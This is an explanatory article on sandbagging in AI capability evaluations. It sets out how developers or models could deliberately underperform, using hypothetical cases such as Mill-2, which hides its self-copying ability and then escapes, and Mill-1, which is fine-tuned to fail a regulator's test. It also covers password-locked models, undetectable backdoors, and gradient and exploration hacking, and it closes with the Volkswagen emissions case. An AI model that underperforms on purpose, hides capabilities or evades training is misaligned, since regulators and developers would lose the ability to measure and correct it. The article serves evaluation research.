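# Developer-induced and model-initiated sandbagging in AI evaluations, and the evidence each leaves

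## Two sources of a deliberately low score

Sandbagging is strategic underperformance on an AI evaluation. A model scores below its ability because someone, or the model itself, expects to benefit from the low score. In developer-induced sandbagging, the organisation responsible for the model trains or configures it to do badly. In model-initiated sandbagging, the model itself chooses to give wrong or weak answers. The two can produce the same score on the same test, but they leave different evidence, so an investigator has to look in different places and rely on different people to supply it.

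### Why a low score can be worth having

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Developers and governments run dangerous-capability evaluations on skills that could cause large-scale harm, such as breaking into computer networks, helping to make a biological weapon or manipulating voters. Some of these tests resemble exams. Claude Mythos 5.2, a model made by Anthropic, rediscovered 89.6% of the 1,829 already public software flaws in the company's benchmark, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Tests for biological risk can also need human participants. For the earlier Mythos 5.1, experts tried to get harmful help from the model, and a tabletop exercise paired PhD-level biologists with AI specialists, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

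Evaluation results matter because a developer's safety policy or a regulator's rule sets a level of ability above which the developer must add safeguards, restrict who can use the model, or tighten security before releasing it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one such policy. Mythos 5.1 was more capable in biology than its predecessor, but Anthropic judged that it still fell short of the policy's next risk tier, so it released the model with the same safeguards as before.

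A score just under the threshold can therefore give a developer under commercial pressure an earlier release, cheaper safeguards and more customers. A model may also benefit from a low score if it has goals that further training or tighter restrictions would frustrate. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) starts from these two incentives to understate what a model can do.

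### What the evaluator has to work with

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it behaves. Training sets the weights, and developers save copies of them, called checkpoints, during training. Developers can also fine-tune an existing model by training it further on a smaller, targeted set of examples. Fine-tuning can change a model's performance on one subject with little effect on most others. Many current models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a tester who can read it sometimes learns why the model gave that answer.

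A model's score depends heavily on elicitation, the work of bringing out its best performance through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or fine-tuning. A tester who does too little of it gets a low score that nobody intended. Anyone who alleges sandbagging has to rule out this problem, called under-elicitation.

How much an evaluator can do depends on access. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes as it runs), and usually permission to fine-tune. Training-record access covers the developer's training data, code, logs and checkpoints, and records of its decisions about how to make the model.

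### The definition and its three conditions

A 2024 paper defined sandbagging as strategic underperformance on an evaluation and named two kinds, "developer sandbagging" and "AI system sandbagging". A case counts only if there is underperformance, it is strategic, and it occurs on an evaluation. The paper illustrated the definition with an imaginary company, WordMill, and its language models, Mill-1 to Mill-6.

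*Strategic* means that the developer or the model lowers the score because it believes it will benefit. The belief counts even if it turns out to be wrong, but a benefit that the developer or model was unaware of does not make the low score strategic. This condition excludes accidents and brings the definition close to the law, where intent is a central condition of responsibility. It is also the hardest condition to establish, because evaluators cannot infer a belief from a score alone.

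*Underperformance* means that the ability a model shows is significantly lower than its actual capability. Actual capability is the best performance the model can reach on the task with the best elicitation techniques currently available.

Any measured score is therefore only a lower bound on a model's capability. A model's actual capability can also rise without any change to its weights, because somebody has invented a better way of prompting it or can run a million attempts per question. Without the strategic condition, the definition would count every older model as having sandbagged until the new technique arrived, which it was not meant to do.

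Since no evaluator can try every method, practical versions limit the effort. One counts whatever a well-resourced actor could get out of the model in a fixed period. An early version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy counted what the model could already do, or could do after extra training that cost less than 1% of the original training. A limit also makes it less likely that fine-tuning teaches the model a skill it never had. If a model passes a chemistry test after a week of chemistry training, the training may have uncovered an existing ability or created a new one.

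The definition fails where it matters most, with a model that can resist fine-tuning and so keeps failing however the tester trains it. The best available elicitation then yields a low score, so by the definition the model's actual capability is low and it is not underperforming. For this case, the 2024 paper proposed defining actual capability as the performance the model would reach if the task were critically valuable to its own goals. That seems to be the right quantity, but no evaluator can measure it directly.

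The word *evaluation* limits sandbagging to capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something, and excludes alignment evaluations, which test whether it would. For example, WordMill finds that Mill-6 is very capable at blackmail, then trains it to be harmless. Mill-6 declines to blackmail anyone in nearly every later test, but starts blackmailing people after its release. This is not sandbagging, because WordMill had already measured the ability and Mill-6 did not hide it. Mill-6 looked better behaved than it was, which is a different problem called deceptive alignment. The distinction depends on what the test measures rather than the skill involved, so sandbagging can occur on a test of whether a model is able to manipulate people, but not on a test of whether it chooses to.

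The restriction leaves out poor work in everyday use, such as a model quietly doing bad research for its developer. Other researchers call this sandbagging too. The 2024 paper excludes it on the grounds that the remedies would differ, but grants that the wider usage is reasonable.

### Three cases from WordMill

WordMill knows from private tests that its model, Mill-1, is much better than humans at changing people's political opinions. Its stakeholders want the model on the market, but Mill-1 must first pass the evaluations of the EU AI Office, the European Union's AI regulator. WordMill knows which persuasion test the office uses, so it fine-tunes Mill-1 to do badly on that test. The model passes, and within weeks political parties are using it to win votes. This is developer-induced sandbagging, and it would leave a good deal of evidence at WordMill: the private results, the fine-tuning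 data, probably an earlier checkpoint that still scores high, and people who took part in the decision.

Mill-2 also deceives its own developer, WordMill. The model has developed goals that WordMill does not share, and it could be modified or destroyed if its full abilities were discovered. It can copy its own weights off the company's servers, but it deliberately makes mistakes in the test for that ability. WordMill deploys it, and soon afterwards it copies itself to data centres around the world. WordMill's records would contain no order to fail the test and no dataset built for that purpose. Any evidence would be in what the model wrote, how it behaved across different tests, or its activations.

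Mill-3 is harder to classify. WordMill fine-tunes it to hold the company's values of promoting diversity, making a lot of profit and treating co-workers with respect. The training data happen to include documents stating that a model needs an evaluation before deployment, that it has to stay below a threshold on each one, and that every evaluation costs the developer €100,000. Mill-3 can recognise a test, infers that staying below the threshold is the profitable course, and does so consistently. Because the model came up with this strategy, this is model-initiated sandbagging. It is unclear whether it is also developer-induced, because nothing in the story shows that WordMill foresaw the result or wanted it. An investigator who found the documents could explain the low score but could not conclude from them that WordMill intended it.

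Mill-2 and Mill-3 both depend on the model noticing that it is being tested, which real models increasingly do. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicions of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026) used AI agents to investigate 19 alignment evaluations and 36 capability evaluations, and found that recent models are getting better at telling the two apart, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like bait. Recognizing a test gives a model the opportunity to sandbag, but neither finding is evidence about whether it has a motive.

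### Where the underperformance can sit

A developer can deliberately lower a model's score in several ways. WordMill did it by changing the model's weights. A more refined version of this method trains the model to fail unless its input contains a password, so that the developer can still use the model's full ability. Van der Weij and colleagues built such models. They also got low scores from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus without changing the weights, by instructing the models to underperform on questions about dangerous subjects. A developer could put a similar instruction in the system prompt, the text that precedes the user's message and that an outside tester normally does not see.

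A third place where a developer can lower a score is the serving software, the programs between the user and the model that screen requests, reroute them or alter the model's activations as it runs. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, share the same underlying model, and Anthropic described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities in the world. Fable 5 runs behind classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests. When Anthropic set those classifiers to block requests outright, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive hacking tests. Anthropic published this result as proof that its safeguards worked. A dishonest developer could secretly run similar software only on the evaluator's account, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars cut their emissions only during tests.

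Finally, the developer can submit a different model under the product's name, such as a smaller one or an early checkpoint. A black-box evaluator has little beyond the developer's word that the tested model is the one on sale. White-box access helps with a hidden instruction or filter if the evaluator runs the weights on its own machines, but it does not by itself help with substitution, because the developer may have supplied the wrong weights.

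The tested version of a model can differ from the released version for innocent reasons, and it can also be the stronger of the two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, received an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic later released. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thinks it plausible that Anthropic weakened the released model on purpose, to keep it below a threshold for models that double the pace of the company's own research. This is a guess based on the gap between the two versions. The day after the release, Anthropic acknowledged in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Even if the guess were right, whether this counts as sandbagging would depend on how actual capability is defined. If no available elicitation can bring the released model back to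 the earlier level, its lower score accurately reflects what it can do.

A model cannot intervene in any of these places, since it does not write its own system prompt or choose which checkpoint goes to the regulator. It can act through its answers, which for an agent include the commands it runs and the files it edits, and through its behaviour during training. Training adjusts the weights in response to what the model does, so a model that holds back in training as well as in tests may influence what it later becomes.

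### Cases at the edge

Some low scores fit neither kind cleanly. Unlearning is training that aims to remove a piece of knowledge from a model, such as how to grow a dangerous virus. It can be shallow, so that the model stops giving the answers but a little fine-tuning brings them back. The model then underperforms by the definition, since fine-tuning is an available elicitation technique. Whether this is sandbagging depends on what the developer believed, and the weights would be the same either way. It is sandbagging if the developer knew how easily the knowledge came back and presented the low score as proof of safety, but a mistake if the developer thought the knowledge was gone.

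Leaving a skill out of training is a different case. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi reports that Anthropic deliberately avoided training Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, and sees this as part of the reason the model cannot chain exploits together as Mythos 5 can. A model that scores low because it never acquired an ability is not underperforming, unless a little elicitation produces that ability.

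A developer can also cause hidden underperformance while trying to prevent it. Models often refuse dangerous questions, which masks their ability, so a developer may train the refusals away before a capability evaluation. If that training removes the refusals but not the reluctance behind them, the model will answer every question but answer some of them badly. This leaves the evaluator worse off, because half-hearted answers look like ignorance and are harder to count than refusals. The developer wanted the opposite result, so this is not developer-induced sandbagging. It is model-initiated only if the model fails because it expects to gain by it, not because of a habit left over from earlier training.

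People acting without the developer's approval can also deliberately lower a model's score. An employee might tamper with the fine-tuning data, or an outsider might plant poisoned text on websites that the developer is likely to scrape. In both cases, the strategy is neither the organisation's nor the model's. The weights could look just as they would if the company had ordered the change, but the company is a victim and has a reason to open its records to the evaluator that a guilty company lacks. The employee's case is harder to classify because the definition counts any entity responsible for the model as the developer, and whether a company is responsible for an employee who broke its rules is a legal question.

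Imitation can lower a model's score without the developer or the model intending it. In the case of Mill-4, a website has collected the answers that much weaker models gave on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and WordMill accidentally includes the site in its training data. Where the weaker models tended to pick B and the right answer is A, Mill-4 now leans towards B. Some quick fine-tuning would probably fix this. Mill-4 is not sandbagging, because its underperformance is not strategic. If WordMill had added the same transcripts on purpose, it would have been sandbagging, and the model could have come out identical, so it may not be possible to tell from the weights alone where a low score came from.

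Mill-5 fails a different condition. It does poorly on two Python programming tests but later proves excellent in other languages. The Python scores were accurate, but people wrongly read them as a measure of general programming ability.

### Withholding in the open

A developer may limit what a model does for the public and say so. Anthropic states in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the two are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Help Net Security reports that when Fable blocks a request, an older model answers instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology). On a hacking test, Fable 5.2 would therefore score well below what its weights can do. This would not deceive anyone, because Anthropic publishes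 the reason and also tests Mythos.

Developers that openly withhold a model's capabilities can disclose this even alongside individual scores. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 through its benchmarks with the safeguards on. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, the model got zero for every task in which the safeguards intervened. Anthropic disclosed this in a note under the results and added that the interventions probably lowered the scores.

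Anthropic's first release of Fable 5 was less open. Its system card, a 319-page document of test results and safeguards, had a paragraph about requests for help with building advanced AI systems. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the model would answer these requests less well than it could, without any visible sign to the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison) reproduces a passage that mentions changes to the prompt, steering vectors (numbers added to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction) and fine-tuning. These methods correspond closely to the places described above. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

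This was probably not sandbagging, because the limits applied to customers and Anthropic's stated purpose, to avoid helping competitors who break its terms of use, was unrelated to lowering a test score. But the method was the same as in sandbagging: answers were weakened without any visible sign. An outside researcher who measured Fable 5's skill at AI research through an ordinary account could therefore have got a weakened result without knowing it. The only warning was a general one, deep in a long document, and it did not identify which answers were affected.

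Researchers and developers protested within hours, and Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. An invisible one could be narrower and ready sooner. Anthropic called this the wrong trade-off and apologised. Opus 4.8 now answers the flagged requests and the user sees a notice each time, so an evaluator can count the interventions and separate them from the model's own failures.

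## What theory says can be inferred about origin

An evaluator who has only the model may be unable to tell an accident like Mill-4's from a deliberate act. They may also be unable to tell whether a low score came from the developer or from the model.

### The argument from identical weights

Suppose an evaluator has a model's weights and can do anything with them: ask the model questions, read its chain of thought, record its activations, or fine-tune it and test it again. Each of these procedures starts from the weights and adds things that the evaluator supplies, such as prompts, training examples and random numbers. The model's history affects the result only by way of the weights. So if two histories end in the same weights, every possible result is exactly as probable under one history as under the other. With $W$ for the weights, $T$ for the result of a test, and $H_1$ and $H_2$ for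 the two histories,

$$P(T \mid W, H_1) = P(T \mid W, H_2).$$

A test result that is equally probable whether the developer induced the sandbagging or the model initiated it gives no reason to favour either explanation. A cleverer test would not help, because it would examine the same weights. To tell the two apart, the evaluator needs evidence from outside the weights: training records, an earlier checkpoint, or testimony from people involved. An earlier checkpoint that still scores high shows roughly when the score fell, and the evaluator can then ask what the developer was doing at the time.

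The argument also applies to the chain of thought. A developer could train a model to write that it should fail a test to avoid further training. If the resulting weights were the same as those of a model that began sandbagging on its own, the same sentence would appear in both cases. The sentence is a reasonable basis for suspecting model-initiated sandbagging, but it doesn't rule out developer training.

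Two training runs that differ only in the developer's motive produce the same weights, apart from small rounding differences between machines. This is because training is a computation, and both runs use the same data in the same order with the same random numbers. A test on the weights therefore cannot reveal an intention that did not change the training.

It is less clear how often the weights coincide when the data differ as well. The closest formal work concerns machine unlearning, where a developer has to show that a model no longer depends on some person's data. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce the same weights. Each training step adjusts the weights by an average over a small batch of examples, and different batches can have almost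 the same average. A developer can therefore replace the batches that contain an unwanted example in a training log, and present a history in which that example never appears. Thudi and colleagues call this forging, and concluded that a developer cannot prove unlearning by pointing to the weights, and can only offer evidence that it followed a particular procedure. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) still relies on this point to argue that researchers should judge a deployed model by its outputs.

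In practice, a forged training history is hard to pass off as real. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, repeated recorded training steps to measure the error caused by hardware and software differences. Forged batches missed the recorded checkpoints by far more than this error, often by several orders of magnitude, so anyone who recomputed the steps would notice. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, proved that data points suitable for forging are very rare. For linear regression and one-layer networks, the set of data points that reproduce a given update to within a tolerance $\epsilon$ has a size on the order of $\epsilon$, and it shrinks faster in many larger problems. A forger would therefore need highly unusual data, which statistical tests could detect.

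Both findings make a false training record harder to pass off as real, but only if the evaluator has the checkpoints and the batches that supposedly produced them. They do not let an evaluator infer more from the final weights alone.

Weights usually carry some trace of the data behind them. In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small language models, BERT and GPT-2, on known mixtures of text categories, then estimated the mixtures from the weights before and after fine-tuning. On BERT, the estimated share of each category was off by 0.046 on average, compared with 0.154 for guessing equal shares. On GPT-2, the error was 0.104. An evaluator might use this kind of method to learn that somebody had fine-tuned a model heavily on virology questions, which would rule out some histories. But the method needs the weights from before fine-tuning, as does the one in *Approximating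 Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025). Those weights are evidence from outside the model being evaluated. They are easy to get if the base version is public, but for most frontier models the developer is the only source.

### An objection to the word "strategic"

In the discussion under *An introduction to AI sandbagging*, the source of the 2024 definition, a reader doubted that it was useful to limit sandbagging to "strategic" cases, since deliberate and accidental ones can look the same from the model's side. The reader compared Mill-4's accidental imitation, where the bad data arrived during the main training run, with the deliberate sabotage of Mill-1, where it arrived during fine-tuning. The model has no access to the developer's intention, so a technical remedy that works on the model alone would treat both cases alike.

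The reply agreed that deliberate underperformance sometimes looks like ordinary underperformance and needs a similar fix, but said that in many other cases it does not, especially for governance. The article also ties developer sandbagging to the risk of misuse by people, and sandbagging by the model to the risk of misalignment, meaning that the model has goals its developer did not intend.

The objection seems right about recovering the true score. An evaluator who only wants to know what Mill-1 can do may fine-tune it in the same way as Mill-4 and need not ask who was responsible. But what should happen afterwards depends on the cause. After an accident, the developer can clean the data and repeat the test. If the developer arranged the failure, a regulator has reason to distrust everything else the company submitted, and perhaps to penalise it. If the model held back, the developer's internal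 results are in doubt too, and the developer has to reconsider what it uses the model for. *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, points out that such a model might also deliberately do poor work when its developer uses it for safety research or to monitor other models. The distinction is therefore worth keeping, but drawing it in a particular case may take evidence that the model cannot supply.

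### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much each piece of evidence should count. The numbers below are invented for illustration. The example assumes that there is only one cause and that, given that cause, the pieces of evidence are independent.

An evaluator sees a surprisingly low score. Before investigating, the evaluator gives a probability of 0.90 to an innocent cause, 0.05 to the developer and 0.05 to the model. Brief fine-tuning then restores the skill. The evaluator thinks this result had a probability of 0.2 if the cause was innocent (Mill-4's imitation would be one such case) and 0.9 if either the developer or the model lowered the score. The high figure is plausible because fine-tuning often restores hidden skills in experiments where researchers trained models to underperform. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives

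$$0.90 \times 0.2 = 0.18, \qquad 0.05 \times 0.9 = 0.045, \qquad 0.05 \times 0.9 = 0.045.$$

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.27, gives about 0.67 for an innocent cause, 0.17 for the developer and 0.17 for the model. The probability that the developer or the model lowered the score on purpose has risen from 10% to 33%, but the ratio between the two is still 1 to 1. Further tests would not change that ratio if their results were equally likely under both explanations.

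The evaluator now searches the developer's records for a dataset of deliberately wrong answers. The table shows three possible outcomes, with each update starting from the probabilities after fine-tuning. The likelihoods are listed in the order innocent, developer, model.

| Outcome of the search | Likelihoods | Innocent | Developer | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | none | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
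| Dataset found | 0.01, 0.6, 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| No dataset, complete records | 0.99, 0.4, 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| No dataset, records the developer could edit | 0.99, 0.95, 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Finding the dataset is strong evidence that the developer was responsible, because it is 30 times as probable in that case as it is if the model was responsible. The evidence is not conclusive, since a company might keep such a dataset for research on sandbagging. If the developer was responsible, the probability of finding the dataset is only 0.6, because the developer could have used a hidden instruction or a filter, which need no dataset.

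If a search of complete records finds no evidence against the developer, the model is about two and a half times as likely as the developer to be the source of the sandbagging. If the developer could edit the records, an empty search tells us almost nothing, because a guilty developer would probably have deleted any incriminating file. Verifying such records from outside is a separate problem. In *SciCheck* (2026), statistical detectors did little better than chance at telling fabricated training runs from honest ones, though spot-checks could catch the fabrications.

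The conclusion also depends on the starting ratio. An evaluator who initially thought the model was nine times as likely as the developer to have caused the sandbagging would still think so after the fine-tuning test. But after finding the dataset, the evaluator would think the developer was about 3.3 times as likely as the model.

The independence assumption is the weakest part of the example. A developer who trained a model on wrong answers leaves both a dataset and a skill that fine-tuning can restore, while a developer who submitted a smaller model leaves neither. Once fine-tuning has restored the skill, the probability that a guilty developer had a dataset is therefore higher than the figure of 0.6, and finding no dataset in complete records should be stronger evidence of the developer's innocence than the table shows.

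### What cryptography proves about hidden behaviour

The example relied on fine-tuning to restore the skill, but cryptographers have proved that, under certain assumptions, someone who controls training can hide behaviour much more securely. Their results concern backdoors, hidden mechanisms that change a model's output when the input carries a secret signal. Van der Weij and colleagues' password-locked models are similar but simpler, since a password restores the skill. In the usual example of a backdoor, a bank buys a loan-approval model, and the dishonest supplier sells customers small changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

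*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves one result for black-box access and another for white-box access. The black-box result applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. A dishonest trainer can add a backdoor so that nobody without the key can feasibly compute even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them.

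The white-box result is stronger but narrower. Even with the architecture, all the weights and the training data, the evaluator cannot feasibly tell whether the model has a backdoor. The proof covers two kinds of simple network, each with a single hidden layer of randomly chosen features. It assumes that computers cannot feasibly solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) for one kind of network, and a problem called planted clique for the other.

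The white-box result also limits what training records can show. The dishonest trainer uses the right algorithm on the right data and interferes only with the random numbers that set part of the network, so an archive of the training data would contain no evidence of the interference. Seeing the random numbers would not help either, because no feasible test can distinguish them from properly generated ones. The evaluator would have to supply the numbers or obtain proof of how the trainer generated them.

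Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a trainer can convert any neural network into one of similar size that behaves identically but does not change under gradient descent, the procedure behind fine-tuning. Fine-tuning such a network would not recover any hidden capabilities. But an evaluator would notice that the weights had not changed, which an honest developer would find hard to explain. They left open whether a backdoor can both survive fine-tuning and be invisible to white-box inspection.

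Two later papers extended the white-box result to deeper networks. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) covered deep networks in general and, with a further assumption about hiding messages in ordinary text, language models. Their theorem applies when developers obfuscate every model before releasing it, rewriting it into an equivalent form that nobody can read, so the honest models are unreadable too. The method needs indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic tool that is far too inefficient for practical use, and Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

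Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, removed the limit on the evaluator's computing power. They measured the total variation distance between the weights that honest training produces and the weights that backdoored training produces. This distance, $\epsilon$, is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. They proved that

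$$\epsilon = \tilde{O}\!\left(\sqrt{m/n}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of values in the input, $m$ is the smaller number to which the first layer compresses them, and the notation ignores constants and slowly growing factors. Someone who had to guess which kind of training produced a given model, starting from even odds, would be right with probability at most $(1+\epsilon)/2$. When $\epsilon$ is close to zero, this is nearly the situation in the identical-weights argument, and no amount of computation on the weights will help.

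The theorem requires that the first layer be a fixed random matrix, that the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and that the inputs be whole numbers in a limited range. Large language models do not meet these conditions, since training adjusts their first layer along with the rest. The backdoor also differs from sandbagging in that it lets the trainer find very different inputs that give nearly the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that, in the lattice-based version of the 2022 work, somebody without the key can efficiently find more effective manipulated inputs than the key provides.

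These theorems therefore do not prove that anyone can hide a dangerous skill in a frontier model from white-box inspection. Hidden triggers are a more immediate problem for black-box testing, and they need no advanced cryptography. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, analysed models that behave differently on inputs that are rare in testing but common in use. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of random test inputs contains the trigger, the evaluator needs about $\ln(1/\eta)/\varepsilon$ random inputs to include the trigger at least once with probability $1-\eta$. If one input per million contains the trigger, the evaluator needs about 3 million tests for a 95% chance of including it. In the worst case, choosing each question based on earlier answers does not remove the problem.

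Srivastava also calculated how many samples are enough to estimate the risk when the evaluator has a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, here to detect whether the trigger is active. This number grows with $1/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the quality of the probe and a perfect probe has $\gamma = 1$, so halving $\gamma$ quadruples it. Measuring $\gamma$ is difficult in practice because it takes examples where the evaluator already knows whether the trigger is active. A probe that detected the trigger would do so whether the developer or the model had introduced the behaviour.

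### Why this is an option for a developer and not obviously for a model

The cryptographic theorems assume that whoever hides the behaviour controls the training or can rewrite the finished model, and keeps a secret key somewhere else. A developer can do all of this, but a model ordinarily cannot choose the random numbers for its own training, edit its own weights, or store a key privately. The information it can use is in its weights and the text it is reading, and a white-box evaluator can have both. If the model initiates the sandbagging, the mechanism that recognises the test and triggers the failure must be there too. That mechanism may be very hard to find, but nobody has deliberately hidden it. A model that writes the training code for its successor would be an exception, because it would have some of the developer's powers.

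The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, has studied how far the comparison holds. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) describes a game in which an attacker prepares a normal function and an altered one that agree on nearly all inputs but differ on a randomly chosen trigger. The defender receives a function and an input, and must decide whether they are the altered function and its trigger. With unlimited computing power, the defender can win if the two functions disagree rarely enough, for example by training several new models on the suspect function's answers and taking a majority vote, since the new models are unlikely to learn the rare exception. With realistic computing power, the attacker wins for some classes of function, under strong cryptographic assumptions.

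ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that neither half of this carries over neatly to a deceptive model. Such a model would choose when to misbehave by careful reasoning, not at random, so the majority vote would probably not work. New models trained from scratch might also develop the same problem. But ordinary training is very unlikely to produce anything as precise as the cryptographic construction. ARC is not entirely reassured by this, because most trained networks are already nearly unreadable even though no one tried to obscure them.

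ARC's best hope for detection is to use information about how the model was trained. In the cryptographic construction, a defender who had the attacker's key could easily spot the altered function. If a model became deceptive through ordinary training, the developer can observe the whole process and has a strong incentive to look. But in developer-induced sandbagging, the developer is the suspect, and an outside evaluator sees only the training information the developer hands over.

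A model has some ways to resist elicitation that don't require control over training. The most speculative is gradient hacking, in which a model interferes with the process that adjusts its weights. For example, it might perform terribly whenever its goals start to shift, so that training doesn't change them. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes this as unlikely to work and likely to require very advanced abilities, and suggests that adding noise to the model or training only parts of it might prevent gradient hacking.

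Exploration hacking is simpler. Reinforcement learning has a model try many actions and strengthens those that earn a high reward, so it can't strengthen an action the model never tries. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that found an unknown flaw in Linux while reading the system's code. If its developer rewards it for breaking into Linux machines, the model can keep the flaw hidden by never using it. This works best when the model already knows the winning action and is unlikely to try it by accident. Showing the model good solutions from another source can defeat the strategy.

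Redwood Research distinguishes hiding a skill from never acquiring it. A model that avoids learning a skill during training ends up without it, so no test of the final weights will find it. The model's low score is accurate, just as it would be if the developer had left the subject out of training. The model's attempts during training might show which happened, if the developer kept them.

### Two purposes of elicitation

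Evaluators often care more about how much harm a model could do than about who lowered its score. Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that people could get out of a model by prompting it, giving it tools or fine-tuning it. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates the most that the model might do by itself if situations in real use trigger dangerous behaviour. Evaluators use much the same techniques for both, but they need different arguments to show that each estimate is a safe upper bound.

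Human-bounding elicitation fits developer-induced sandbagging best, because in a case like Mill-1, the harm comes from people who use the model after its release. A team of testers stands in for those people, and the bound holds if the team is at least as capable as they are. Redwood Research's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, which is probably larger and more skilled than the likely pool of lone terrorists. The bound goes out of date as the public discovers better techniques, so the developer has to repeat the evaluation. The developer can act on a worse result only while it still controls the weights.

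This comparison of skill and labour fails when a password unlocks the capability. A customer who has bought the password needs no skill, so even an excellent team of testers without it might get less out of the model than an ordinary buyer. The team can still set a valid bound if fine-tuning restores the capability without the password, but the cryptographic results show that this need not always be possible.

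Generalization-bounding elicitation is suited to model-initiated sandbagging, where the users' skill matters less than whether the model is withholding a capability it would later use. To trust the bound, an evaluator has to argue either that the model is unlikely to be sandbagging or that the elicitation would have removed any sandbagging.

One argument that sandbagging is unlikely is that a model that holds back on only a few tasks may have a conspicuous gap in its abilities, while one that holds back on many gives its developer more chances to train the behaviour away. This argument is weaker for skills whose normal level nobody can predict, such as fooling a probe. Redwood Research also argued that models of the time were barely able to reason about such a strategy, but that argument weakens as models get better at recognising tests.

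The alternative is to train the sandbagging away, which requires training on tasks where the model would sandbag. An evaluator with ten dangerous tasks might train on five and test on the other five. If the model sandbags only on a task about colluding with other AI systems, and that task is in the test set, training won't address the sandbagging. The evaluator would then see a low score on collusion even though the elicitation looked thorough.

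The quality of the training examples sets another limit. Redwood Research argues that fine-tuning on good demonstrations brings a model up to the level of the demonstrations or the level it can imitate, whichever is lower. If a model still plays chess worse than a grandmaster after training on grandmasters' games, it probably could not play at that level before. If it plays as well as a grandmaster, it might have been hiding superhuman ability that the demonstrations could not reveal. A model might also be good at a task only when it uses a method that no human would demonstrate. Imitating people would then make it look weaker than it is, even if the training had removed all sandbagging.

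## Case reports of tests that were gamed

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-documented case of a company building a product to cheat an official test. In a 2017 plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that about 585,000 vehicles sold in the United States from 2009 to 2015 had software that recognised emissions tests and let the cars pollute more when no test was running. Low emissions passed the test, just as a low score passes a dangerous-capability evaluation. Investigators eventually had road measurements, the software, internal emails and a confession, so the case shows what each kind of evidence added.

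### How the software recognised a test

US regulators test cars on a dynamometer, a kind of treadmill, while the driver follows a published speed profile. The main profile, FTP-75, lasts about 31 minutes and covers 17.8 km. Publishing the profile lets any laboratory repeat the test, but it also lets a manufacturer write software that recognises it.

Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It* (2017), worked out how Volkswagen's software did this. They analysed the code of the computer that controls the engine, along with technical documents from its maker, Bosch, that car-tuning enthusiasts had traded online. When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. The permitted ranges were so wide that ordinary driving usually met them too. The car then began in test mode, and the software tracked the time $t$ and the distance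 $d$ travelled. For each known test $i$, it stored a lower and an upper limit on the distance a car would have covered by that time:

$$d_i^{\text{lower}}(t) \le d(t) \le d_i^{\text{upper}}(t).$$

Later versions stored up to seven pairs of limits. The car could stay in test mode until it had gone outside every pair at least once since starting, and then the software switched to road mode. A car might therefore run clean on the road for a while, but it was unlikely to pollute heavily during a test.

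Road mode had commercial advantages. Feeding exhaust gas back into the engine reduces nitrogen oxides (NOx), the pollutant at issue, but it produces more soot and wears out the soot filter. Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, made larger engines that injected a urea solution to break down NOx. Using less of the solution on the road let Audi fit a smaller tank, which left more boot space, and let customers drive further between services.

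### From a discrepancy to an admission

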